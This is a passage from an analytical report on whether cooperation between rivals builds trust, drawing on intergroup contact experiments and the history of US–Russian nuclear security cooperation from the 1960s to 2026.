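Partners learn much about each other after they join, which the simple example leaves out by treating the decision to join as the only evidence. Visiting specialists see whether the other side's records match its stores and whether its staff admit mistakes. Some of this may be better evidence of trustworthiness than the decision to join. If a state hides an accident from its partners, for example, they have reason to wonder what else it would hide. Most of what visitors see, though, concerns competence, and a state with almost any foreign policy could run a warehouse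 well.

*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and building long-term trust. If a government rewards every cooperative act with money or concessions, even an untrustworthy rival has a good reason to cooperate. Paying for a project can therefore be the best way to get plutonium locked up, even though it is a poor way to learn the rival's intentions.

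### From colleagues to countries

Even if the people in a project come to trust each other, they may treat their colleagues as exceptions. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in research on prejudice. In 1954 the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities. Threat-reduction projects usually meet the last three conditions. Equal status is harder to achieve when one side pays for the work and inspects the results.

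The most influential review of this research, Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), is optimistic. It combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries and found that more contact went with less prejudice. The average correlation was modest, at about −0.21, which means contact accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Goodwill towards the people met seems to extend almost fully to their whole group, since the correlation was −0.23 for attitudes towards those people and −0.21 for attitudes towards the group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

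Most of the studies were surveys, however, and less prejudiced people may seek out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp tried to allow for this and found larger effects in studies where people had no choice about the contact. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, applied a stricter test, including only studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the results at least a day after the contact began. They found only 27. Of the 27 comparisons they could analyse, 24 favoured contact, and prejudice fell by a substantial 0.39 standard deviations on average.

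But the larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which often means that researchers have left small studies with disappointing results unpublished. The average effect was only 0.016 in the three studies whose researchers had set out their analysis in advance, though that is too few studies to settle the matter. The review also found no study of racial or ethnic contact among people over 25, an age group that includes nearly everyone who runs a weapons laboratory or a foreign ministry.

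*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020) reports an experiment by Salma Mousa that measured behaviour both inside and outside the joint activity. Mousa recruited amateur football teams in two cities for two-month leagues. The teams were made up of Iraqi Christians whom the Islamic State group had driven from their homes in 2014, and many Christians believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. She added players to every team, randomly assigning some teams three Muslims, who had also fled the Islamic State, and the others more Christians.

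Afterwards, Christians on the mixed teams were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would accept a mixed team the next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims.

Mousa also gave each player a voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car, and invited the players to a mixed social evening. She let them donate their survey payment either to a Christian organisation or to one that helped both communities. She detected no difference between players from mixed and all-Christian teams on any of these measures. Playing on a mixed team also did not make Christians more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for their suffering, although players on those teams did become more likely to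 call Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions arbitrary.

The gap may partly exist because driving to Mosul takes more time and courage than voting for a prize. The experiment could also have missed small effects outside the league. But Mousa compared the two directly and found that the effect on behaviour within football was at least about 30 percentage points larger than the effect on behaviour outside it.

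Later research suggests that this pattern is common. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, reviewed 41 experiments whose designs the researchers had registered publicly before analysing the results. In the 25 that separated the effect of contact from that of other activities such as training, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a yes-or-no outcome from 50 to 54 per cent. Meeting all four of Allport's conditions did not make the effect larger. In the few experiments that allowed the comparison, the effect on attitudes and behaviour towards the whole group was 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller than the effect on outcomes that included the people participants had met.

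Two studies in Lowe's review resemble joint technical work more closely than football does. One randomly assigned Norwegian army recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks. Living with members of ethnic minorities improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but not their view of whether immigrants made Norway a better place to live. The other randomly mixed Hindus and Muslims on production teams in an Indian factory. Hindus' attitudes improved only on teams whose tasks required constant coordination, and those were also the teams that mixing made less productive. If the same holds for laboratories, partners who design and test something together would gain more goodwill than partners who only deliver and receive equipment, but they might also take longer to finish.

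### How far the findings apply to states

These experiments measured friendliness and prejudice, whereas strategic trust is a belief about what a government will do. One can exist without the other, as when Sadat and Begin made peace despite disliking each other. The experiments' subjects were mostly students, young adults and other private citizens, and none had to decide whether to leave their country open to attack.

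The findings apply most directly to participant trust. They make it plausible that American and Russian engineers who solve problems together will want to keep working together, but they also give some reason to doubt that the engineers will think better of the other country as a whole.

Participants may also have good reasons not to generalise. A Christian footballer who has met three decent Muslims has learned at least a little about Muslims in his area, but an American physicist who has met thirty honest Russian physicists has learned very little about the Russian president, who is not part of that group. She may even learn that her Russian colleagues are afraid of their own government, which would be a reason to trust that government less.

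The political scientist H. D. Forbes argued in 1997 that contact can cure individual prejudice but not conflict between groups, which is a broader version of this objection. Pettigrew and Tropp reply that many social psychologists would reject the distinction, because an attitude change that spreads widely enough is a change in the group. That may be true of neighbourhoods and schools, where contact can reach a large share of the people involved. A weapons programme brings together at most a few thousand specialists from countries of well over a hundred million people, so it cannot change relations by changing average opinion and would have to work through the few people who make policy.

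### Scientists do not set strategy

Scientists who trust their foreign colleagues still have to persuade presidents, defence ministers and general staffs to share that trust. These leaders rely on intelligence assessments and war plans, and military planners tend to focus on what a rival could do, because its intentions can change faster than its arsenal. News of a successful project may never get beyond the agency that paid for it. Security officials may also see scientists' foreign friendships as a risk, so governments may discount the judgement of their own people with the most experience of the other side.

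Some scientists do reach political leaders, as Velikhov did with Gorbachev. But their technical expertise gives them no special authority on whether the other government will keep its word.

### Keeping the project separate on purpose

Governments often want joint work to stay separate from the rest of a relationship. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before he was due in Moscow. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, received him anyway, and they signed the ABM Treaty. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station, which neither country could operate alone.

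The main argument for compartmentalisation is that it protects the work. The danger from poorly guarded plutonium does not shrink when two governments quarrel over Ukraine or Taiwan, so it makes little sense to let the quarrel stop the guards' training. Separation also makes it harder for either side to use the project as leverage. If Washington has said that it will continue a project whatever happens elsewhere, Moscow gains less by threatening to end it. Separation also makes the project easier to approve, because sceptical legislators can vote for better locks without endorsing the regime that will use them.

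Mistrust spreads between issues too. Andornino and Caffarena (2024) argue that growing mistrust between the United States and China is likely to make mistrust pervasive in international politics. Keeping a project separate from other disputes protects it from some of that mistrust. The alternative, which diplomats call linkage, makes progress on one issue depend on behaviour elsewhere. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II arms treaty, and the Senate never ratified it.

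The barrier between a joint project and the wider relationship also stops trust from spreading beyond the project. Managers may forbid their staff to discuss anything outside the project, and might not share what they learn with the officials who assess the rival's intentions. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. The exchange continued through the Kargil war and later crises, but the two governments have remained deeply suspicious of each other.

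Compartmentalisation also makes it harder to infer trustworthiness from cooperation. An untrustworthy state can safely join a sealed-off project because joining commits it to nothing else. That brings the two probabilities in the worked example closer together, and if they were equal, joining would reveal nothing. Linkage has the opposite effect. A state that keeps cooperating even when it must give up something it wants elsewhere provides stronger evidence of trustworthiness, but fewer linked projects will last long enough to provide it.

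The better policy depends on the project's purpose. If the danger is urgent, the case for separating the project from wider politics is strong, but officials should not then expect it to improve the wider relationship. If the purpose is mainly political, separation defeats it. A government that wants some of both can protect funding and site visits from political disputes while having experienced participants brief strategic planners. This might help information reach the planners, but it would also give the rival's specialists more reason to present their government favorably.

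### Trust between leaders

Wheeler's work on leaders avoids the problem of authority, because leaders can act on their own trust. In *Trusting Enemies* he also reverses Kydd's order, in which signals come before trust. He argues that an enemy's signals usually remain ambiguous until the leaders have some trust in each other. Face-to-face meetings can create this trust if each leader comes to see the other as a human being with fears, and accepts that his own country's weapons may be causing some of those fears.

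Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. Two years later they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. In Moscow in 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. Scientists could not have signed the treaty or withdrawn that description on their government's behalf.

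The case also shows how much depends on the individuals. Reagan's trust in Gorbachev had changed American policy, although the treaty still included extensive inspections. George H. W. Bush did not simply inherit that trust. When he became president in January 1989, after eight years as Reagan's vice-president, he ordered a review of policy towards Moscow that took months.

Technical cooperation does not play the main role in Wheeler's argument either. Specialists help most when a leader is already willing to act, as with the seismic stations in Kazakhstan. They can also give a leader who is considering meeting an enemy first-hand knowledge of how the other side works, provided someone in the leader's office is willing to ask them.

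## What trust did joint nuclear work with Moscow create?

American officials tried to make Soviet nuclear weapons safer about thirty years before CTR began. Their first attempt, between 1961 and 1963, concerned the permissive action link, a lock that blocks a weapon's arming circuit until someone enters the right code. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases had found American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a lone sentry. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962.

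An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so Kennedy's advisers wanted Moscow to have locks too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech.

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asked why states with more experience of nuclear safety sometimes share what they know with rivals and sometimes withhold it. Most earlier explanations stressed that helping a rival could hurt a government politically or spread weapons know-how. Using interviews and archives, he argued that the complexity of the technology also matters. The principle of an early permissive action link can be explained in a sentence, and Soviet engineers could build their own version without seeing an American one. Neither government had to open a laboratory, so the United States could share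 the idea even though the two countries had almost no contact on nuclear weapons.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) instead concludes from the same case that earlier contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. Soviet scientists had been meeting Americans at Pugwash conferences since 1957, which may have made them readier to take the idea seriously. But a public speech needs no prior relationship, so the case fits Ding's argument better. It is also hard to tell whether the American hints influenced Soviet locks, or whether the gesture improved anyone's opinion of Washington.

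### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 the United States had still not ratified the treaty, partly because its officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment that year, the two countries tried measuring from close up. Soviet specialists worked at the Nevada test site in August, and Americans worked at Semipalatinsk in September. One method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the specialists could estimate the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened.

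The cable could also pick up electromagnetic signals that might reveal something about the bomb's design. Evgeny Avrorin, a senior scientist at the Soviet weapons laboratory in Chelyabinsk-70, recalled that his side struggled even to explain this worry without giving away secrets. Filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need, solved the problem.

Avrorin tells the story in Siegfried Hecker's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, a chapter of the 2016 book *Doomed to Cooperate*. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory when the cooperation began, gathered the recollections of American and Russian participants. Avrorin thought the experiment's most important result was a certain level of mutual trust. His colleague Rodion Voznyuk remembered thinking that the experiment was a one-off whose importance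 would fade.

The experiment led to a treaty between the two governments with more intrusive checks, which came into force in 1990. It also started a working relationship between their laboratories. Paul White of Los Alamos had met Russian specialists during the negotiations for the experiment, and in 1992 he became his laboratory's contact for Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR).

### What CTR removed

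Congress set aside $400 million for the first year of what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme. By May 2013, when the American agreement with Russia was about to expire, the programme had produced the results below. They come from the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that ran much of the work.

| Result | By May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
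|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile launchers destroyed | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines destroyed | 33 | 40 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | 906 | 906 |
| Bombers eliminated | 155 | 155 |
| Warhead storage sites with improved security | 24 | 24 |
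| Train shipments of warheads | 616 | 829 |

The top line needs careful reading. DTRA later explained in a summary that destroying the missiles deactivated "up to" 7,616 of their warheads, which is different from dismantling them. Even without the cooperation, arms control treaties would have required Russia to destroy many of the missiles, though it would probably have done so more slowly.

Cooperation on warhead security went further than any treaty. *Beyond Arms Control* (2020) puts the contracts for transporting warheads and protecting those in storage at more than $2 billion. The storage sites' locations were secret even from treaty inspectors, so the two sides referred to each site by number when they discussed progress. When the United States supplied new railcars for warheads, Russia agreed to scrap two old ones for each new one, so that American money would not increase Russia's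 capacity to move weapons.

CTR did well on the first of the four outcomes, completing the task, but its totals are weak evidence of trust. The programmes to secure plutonium and enriched uranium are more informative, because some went much better than others under the same two governments.

### Why work on nuclear materials grew and then stalled

*Striking a Balance*, a 2005 study by Talmadge that drew on interviews with American and Russian participants, compared work run by government negotiators with work run by the laboratories. The negotiators started in early 1992 with about $10 million. Committees in Washington had to approve their talking points, so they managed only about one serious exchange every few months. In September 1993 they agreed on a model security system for a fuel factory at Elektrostal. It would protect a production line for low-enriched uranium, which is useless for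 a bomb, but not the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium elsewhere in the plant.

In April 1994 Charles Curtis, a senior official at the US Energy Department, told Hecker to try the same task through the laboratories. Within six weeks Hecker was signing contracts at Arzamas-16, the closed city where the Soviet Union had designed its first atomic bomb. By the end of the year, scientists had largely finished a security system at Building 116 of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, where only a decrepit fence and an unarmed night watchman had protected bomb-grade uranium. This early laboratory work cost less than $2 million. By the end of 1996 the laboratories were working at nine sites, all of moderate or high importance. The government-run programme reached 17 other sites in the mid-1990s, but most held little material or did no sensitive work.

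The scientists also found a way around a Russian law that kept foreigners out of the most secret buildings. Russian officials would certify in writing that they had installed the equipment, and Russian institutes would supply technical reports, photographs and videotape of it in use. In the winter of 1997–98 both governments accepted these "assurances" for the four plants that assembled and dismantled Russian warheads. The Energy Department accepted lighter checks than it could have demanded, which is a sign of trust, though only within the project.

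The agreement did not last. In 1997 a group of mid-level Energy Department officials began taking control of the programme from the laboratories. They had reasonable complaints. The laboratories had no overall plan for which sites to secure first, and some promoted their own products. Scientists sometimes chose tasks to build trust, even when others would have protected the material sooner.

But the officials then wrote standard guidelines without consulting the Russians and applied them to projects already under way. In 1999 the officials refused to sign new contracts at six of Russia's most sensitive sites unless Americans could go inside. That October the two governments signed another agreement that allowed assurances, but the department still withheld the contracts.

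Russia was tightening its control too. Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister who had protected the laboratory work, resigned in 1998. The Federal Security Service (FSB), led from that year by Vladimir Putin, had long suspected that scientific cooperation was a cover for spying. The laboratories had included FSB officers in their early discussions, but the new arrangements excluded the officers until after governments had negotiated. To the FSB, the American demand for access seemed to confirm its suspicions.

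The laboratories had started at some of the most secret sites in Russia, which contradicts the obvious explanation Talmadge considered, that the partners had finished the easy jobs and were left with the hard ones. That explanation also doesn't account for the experience of the Russian navy, which worked with a team of four specialists from American laboratories and insisted on keeping the same people. By January 2001, security work had begun at every site that held the navy's reactor fuel and at 41 of its 42 weapons sites. Americans then had no physical access to 73 per cent of the buildings at Russia's weapons laboratories, but they had access to every building at the naval fuel sites.

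Keeping the same people together probably helped, but the naval programme differed in other ways. It received less than a tenth of the American money for nuclear material security between 1996 and 1999, so few officials fought over it. The Russian navy had unusual political independence, and a powerful US senator defended the American laboratory in charge. Talmadge acknowledged that details of the programme remained unclear.

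She also warned that the whole effort would take another 13 years at its current pace. In February 2005 Putin and George W. Bush agreed to speed it up, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2008) found that the planned American-sponsored upgrades in Russia were almost complete, although some buildings remained outside the programme. Presidents could therefore restart a stalled programme, which fits Talmadge's view that the work needed strong political backing as well as scientific leadership.

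### How engineers worked around secrets

Warhead safety was a more sensitive subject than the physical security of uranium. Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist at Arzamas-16, proposed talks about it during a visit to Los Alamos in December 1992. According to CISAC, Russian weapons scientists blamed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster partly on the isolation of Soviet reactor designers, who could not learn from foreign peers. Russia was now moving and dismantling warheads in unprecedented numbers. While the two governments worked out the rules, scientists held four symposia on unclassified subjects such as risk analysis and hazardous materials. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement followed in December 1994. The governments renewed it in 2000 for five years, and Ding's account of the cooperation runs to 2007.

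The partners completed more than a hundred projects. At a workshop in Arzamas-16 in June 2000, Americans explained that they used an ordinary industrial solvent to remove high explosive stuck to other warhead parts. A Russian specialist called the information a gift. The Americans could share it, and he could use it, without either side revealing its warhead designs.

A project known by its Russian initials, TOBOS, used the same approach on a larger scale. Russia wanted to monitor warheads inside their containers, both in storage and in transit. The Moscow institute VNIIA and the American laboratory Sandia developed the equipment using a mock warhead store that opened in Moscow in December 1999. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes the store. A truck delivered a container, and a crane unloaded it. Staff checked the contents, attached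 a monitoring device and moved the container into a vault. From there the device regularly reported its condition to a control room and to another VNIIA building about 15 kilometres away.

VNIIA had designed the store to include the main steps of a real one but leave out the classified details. The engineers could study how the sensors, software and staff worked together without the Americans having to see a Russian warhead. Sandia also sent its monitoring system to Moscow for testing, and VNIIA sent the Russian one to Sandia.

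TOBOS then took the Russian system to a defence ministry research centre in the north of St Petersburg, where specialists tested it in storage, on a vehicle and on a train. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA told Hecker that, as far as he knew, this was the only project under the agreement that actively involved both countries' laboratories and military agencies. The Russian ministry later began introducing some of the technology at its own facilities.

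Ding argues that work like this requires sustained contact for two reasons. First, much of the knowledge is tacit. An engineer who has spent months adjusting a sensor knows things about its false alarms that are not in the manual. Second, the more closely a device is fitted to a particular weapon or storage site, the more its users may reveal by asking for help. Partners need time to learn which questions are safe, and some confidence that the other side is not trying to learn secrets.

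### Ding's other cases

Ding compared the Soviet and Russian cases with China and Pakistan. In the 1990s the United States withheld complex safety technology from China, where its laboratories had far fewer contacts. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 Washington worried that militants might seize a Pakistani weapon.

David Sanger and William Broad of the New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million on training and equipment for Pakistan, including night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. The administration had also debated sharing permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, but decided against it. By then the American locks were far more sophisticated than those of 1962, and engineers built them deep into the weapon. Pakistani officials feared that American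 technology might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads. As Ding's argument would predict, the United States provided simple help without close ties but did not share the complex device.

Legal restrictions are another possible explanation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states but not Pakistan, and Sanger and Broad reported that legal restrictions were the reason for the decision on the locks. Politics also complicates the comparison, because Washington was on much better terms with Moscow in 1994 than with Beijing after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Four cases are too few to separate these influences. The details of TOBOS are stronger evidence for Ding's argument than the comparison between countries, because they show engineers using a long relationship to solve the problem he describes.

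He also treats trust between specialists as a condition for sharing complex technology. This leaves open whether sharing it makes their governments trust each other.

### The break over Kosovo

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and Russia broke off contacts with the United States. William Moon, who managed American work on Russian warhead security, describes what followed in an account for the Stanley Center. He had a phone call every two weeks with General Vladimir Frolov of the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian defence ministry that guards nuclear warheads. Moon told Frolov that the American work would continue. Frolov replied that technical visits would stop for one month and senior exchanges for three. Moon told the Pentagon and the White House, so they knew that Russia planned to resume both.

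Moon attributes the programme's survival to the relationship he and his colleagues had built over more than four years of visits and calls. The calls helped Washington interpret the break. But Frolov's directorate also had a strong financial reason to continue. The programme had grown from a first project worth $3 million to more than $50 million a year, and Russia had defaulted on its debts the previous August. The work survived partly because both sides kept it separate from the war.

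In the same year, officials were arguing over inspection and access to nuclear materials. That dispute was still blocking contracts at the six sensitive sites months after the bombing ended, so in this case it did longer-lasting damage than the war.

### Opening the warhead stores

The most plausible example of a wider political effect is the Russian government's agreement in April 2002 to let Americans visit its warhead storage sites. The Stimson Center's *2000 Russian Ministry of Defense Visit* (2020), another account from the American side, traces the decision to General Igor Valynkin. He took charge of the 12th Main Directorate in 1997 and for a year refused even to speak to Americans by phone. He inspected his own sites instead and, according to a story among his officers, dismissed 17 of about 40 commanders.

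The United States had supplied 123 kilometres of security fencing, but Russian crews were installing only 20 kilometres a year. American officials could not legally pay contractors to speed this up unless they could check the work, and Russian law kept them out.

In the summer of 2000 Valynkin visited a US Air Force base in Wyoming. His hosts had planned to show him only the outside of a weapons bunker. He pointed out that an American general had already been inside a Russian one, and after a tense half-hour they let him in. Over the next year and a half he argued personally to Putin that Americans should have access to the Russian sites. According to the Stimson account, he probably would not have done so without the Wyoming visit.

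If this is right, a former opponent of the cooperation brought his head of state an argument for openness that came from a joint project. But the resulting access was narrow. Americans could visit each site before the work, halfway through and at the end, to look at the facility from the outside. Russia received security systems in return, and Russians rarely visited American sites.

The timing also suggests that Putin was making a limited bargain. In December 2001 the United States had announced, over his objections, that it would leave the ABM Treaty. Four months later he decided to open the stores, which shows that he could accept American help with fences while the two governments disagreed about missile defence. Relations had also improved after the attacks of September 2001, which made both governments more afraid of nuclear terrorism.

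In 2002, Russian officers gave the Americans a closer look at their methods than they had to. Moon recalls in *2002 Russian Ministry of Defense Nuclear Security Exercise* that the Americans had a right to check that Russia was using their equipment as intended. The 12th Main Directorate could have shown them trucks in a garage, but it invited them to a forest in the Russian Far East, where about 1,000 troops were practising how to put out a fire on a convoy, raise a sunken truck and take back a stolen warhead. The exercise area contained no real nuclear weapons and was not a military base, so the officers could show their tactics without exposing a secret site.

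### How far the trust went

Apart from the completed tasks, trust among participants is the best documented of the four outcomes. Kassianova and Hecker (2023), in *The Human Dimension*, call personal relationships and trust integral to the laboratory work. Most of the testimony comes from people who built these programmes, but some of it runs against their interest. Roger Hagengruber of Sandia said that the US government later wasted money and that companies and former officials exploited the Russians. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, admitted that curiosity and money first drew his institute in. These admissions make the rest of their accounts easier to believe, and Talmadge's comparison of the programmes supports them with evidence that does not depend only on fond memories.

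It is much harder to find a change in either government's wider policy. In March 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a directive that supported cooperation between the weapons laboratories, partly to sustain the skills of Russia's weapons scientists. Steve Andreasen, who worked on the directive at the National Security Council, said that contacts between experts had helped shape it.

But the directive also served Clinton's goal of getting Russia to accept a complete ban on nuclear tests, because Russian scientists needed other ways to keep their weapons safe. The Russians believed that the US energy secretary had promised them modern high-speed computers, which weapons designers could use for simulations. The American government was willing to help Russia prevent accidental warhead explosions, but the State and Commerce Departments refused to allow the sale because the computers might also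 help Russia design better warheads.

Decisions outside the laboratories show even less sign of strategic trust. NATO admitted three former Soviet allies in March 1999 despite Russian objections. In April 2000 Putin approved a military doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia both kept large forces ready to strike each other. The joint work may have prevented worse decisions, but nobody has produced good evidence that it did.

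### Collapse, need and money

Sceptics can explain much of the cooperation without trust. The Soviet collapse left thousands of weapons in newly independent states and weakened the agencies that would normally have kept foreigners away. Talmadge herself says that the disorder in Moscow allowed Mikhailov's ministry and the laboratories to act on their own. Russia was also poor, and the United States was willing to pay. As the Russian state recovered, the FSB and the foreign ministry regained control and the work became harder. The cooperation ended in the following decade.

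These explanations account well for when nuclear access became possible, but less well for who got it. The Joint Verification Experiment took place three years before the Soviet Union fell, so collapse was not necessary for every kind of access. Annual American spending on nuclear material security rose from about $40 million in 1995 to more than $170 million in 2001, yet access at the most sensitive sites got worse in those years. The navy and the weapons laboratories belonged to the same impoverished state, but the navy gave Americans far more access for far less money.

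Two results from September 1993 suggest how money and trust each contributed. Government negotiators, who had millions of dollars but little trust, reached an agreement covering uranium at Elektrostal that could not have been used in a bomb. By the end of that month, Sandia and its partners had about 40 small projects under way with Russian specialists, worth $500,000 in all. These projects helped prepare for the warhead safety agreement, but half a million dollars could not have secured a single large plant. The Americans and Russians needed both money and trust to protect dangerous material quickly. Participant trust achieved something substantial without requiring either government to change its mind about the other.

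## Why did US–Russian nuclear cooperation end?

The joint nuclear work ended in stages, and Russia began to withdraw while its relations with Washington were fairly good. In 2010 it announced it would leave the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. That year the two presidents also signed New START, a treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Roth (2015), in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, notes that Russia had talked of leaving the centre since the early 2000s. The conflict over Ukraine, which began in 2014, therefore cannot explain why the decline started.

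### The quarrel over terms

By the late 2000s, Americans had visited nearly all of Russia's permanent warhead storage sites and most of the buildings that held nuclear material usable in a bomb. According to Roth, Moscow found the visits harder to accept as it became more assertive and felt less dependent on American help. Russian officials also objected to the donor-recipient relationship, in which they often had too little say in plans for their own sites.

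Liability was a more concrete grievance. The 1992 umbrella agreement protected the US government and its contractors from almost all claims for accidents in Russia, even those involving nuclear or chemical weapons. The issue nearly prevented the agreement's renewal in 2006. Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain* reports that when the next renewal approached, Washington sent Moscow a draft almost identical to the existing text. On 10 October 2012, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that his government did not want another extension. The Foreign Ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework".

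US officials told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that their Russian counterparts no longer needed the money and were more concerned about guarding state secrets, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement*. But a source in the Russian Defence Ministry told Kommersant that the government would have to find $300–400 million a year to replace American funds, according to a news digest from Harvard's Belfer Center.

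The umbrella agreement expired on 17 June 2013, three days after the two governments had signed a narrower replacement. Horner and Collina report in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that the new agreement left out Russia's Defence Ministry, so joint work on warhead storage and transport ended. Russia also took over destroying its missiles and chemical weapons, at its own expense. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, remained a partner, so work on nuclear materials could continue. After an accident, Russia could now start legal proceedings if 90 days of talks failed. A State Department official called this "more of an equal partnership". Thomas Moore, a former aide to Senator Lugar, thought the joint effort was always going to end and now had.

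That September the two governments signed another agreement, which let their nuclear laboratories do research together. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, called the two countries equal partners, each paying its own costs. Six months before it annexed Crimea, Russia was still willing to start new nuclear cooperation if it liked the terms.

### Crimea, sanctions and plutonium

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the Obama administration suspended cooperation on nuclear energy and barred Russian scientists from doing research in Energy Department laboratories. It tried to keep nuclear security work going because it thought this served American interests.

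Russia ended most of this cooperation in December 2014. Officials from both countries signed a three-page document in Moscow on 16 December, and the work stopped on New Year's Day, according to UpNorth's *Russia discontinues cooperation with US to secure nuclear materials*, which relays Boston Globe reporting. The public learned of the decision only in January, which may be why some accounts date the break to 2015.

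Arms Control Today (2015) reported that the decision left security upgrades unfinished at eight Rosatom sites that held weapons-usable material and ended American help with maintaining earlier upgrades. Americans could still help return Russian-supplied highly enriched uranium from third countries, advise Russia's civilian nuclear regulator and work at a handful of sites outside Rosatom, including the Kurchatov Institute.

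The United States was pulling back too. In the same month, Congress withheld the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for nuclear material security in Russia. Roth points out that money left over from earlier years could have paid for substantial work if Russia had allowed it. A year later, Congress banned nonproliferation aid to Russia unless the administration issued a national security waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*.

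On 3 October 2016 Putin suspended the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which committed each country to making 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium unusable in weapons. The United States had promised to turn its share into reactor fuel at a plant in South Carolina. When the estimated cost of that programme rose to $30 billion and then to $50–60 billion, the Obama administration proposed diluting the plutonium and burying it instead. Russian officials objected that someone could dig up the plutonium and use it in weapons. They also said any change needed Russia's approval, and the agreement did require both sides to accept a new method in writing.

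Moscow had a fair complaint about how Washington handled the planned change in method, but the change had not yet happened. Congress was still paying for the plant, and formal talks on the new method had not begun, according to Reif's *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (2016). Putin's conditions for resuming the agreement also had little to do with plutonium. He wanted the United States to lift its sanctions, compensate Russia for them and reduce its forces in countries that had joined NATO after 2000. Under the draft law, the United States would also have to repeal the Magnitsky Act, which punishes Russian officials for human rights abuses, according to TASS's *Russia may restart plutonium deal if US cancels Magnitsky Act*.

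Two days later Russia announced that it was also suspending the 2013 research agreement and ending a 2010 agreement on research reactors. "We can no longer trust Washington in such sensitive areas", the Foreign Ministry said, referring to the modernisation and security of nuclear facilities. By then, American and Russian specialists had worked together in those areas for more than twenty years.

### From the invasion of Ukraine to late 2026

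By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two countries had little joint nuclear security work left. The invasion did more damage to arms control. The United States suspended the strategic stability talks that Putin and President Joe Biden had started the previous year. New START inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its numerical limits.

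On 27 October 2025, Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the plutonium agreement altogether. His 2016 decree had promised to keep the plutonium out of weapons, and that promise still appears to apply, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent expert group (*Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement*, 2025). The promise barely constrains Russia, because it has far more weapons-grade plutonium than it needs.

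New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By September the two countries had no nuclear arms control treaty in effect, and the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

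On 20 October Ryabkov, again speaking for Moscow, said it did not yet see the conditions for resuming strategic stability talks with Washington, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). The two countries' intelligence services were nevertheless discussing the release of prisoners.

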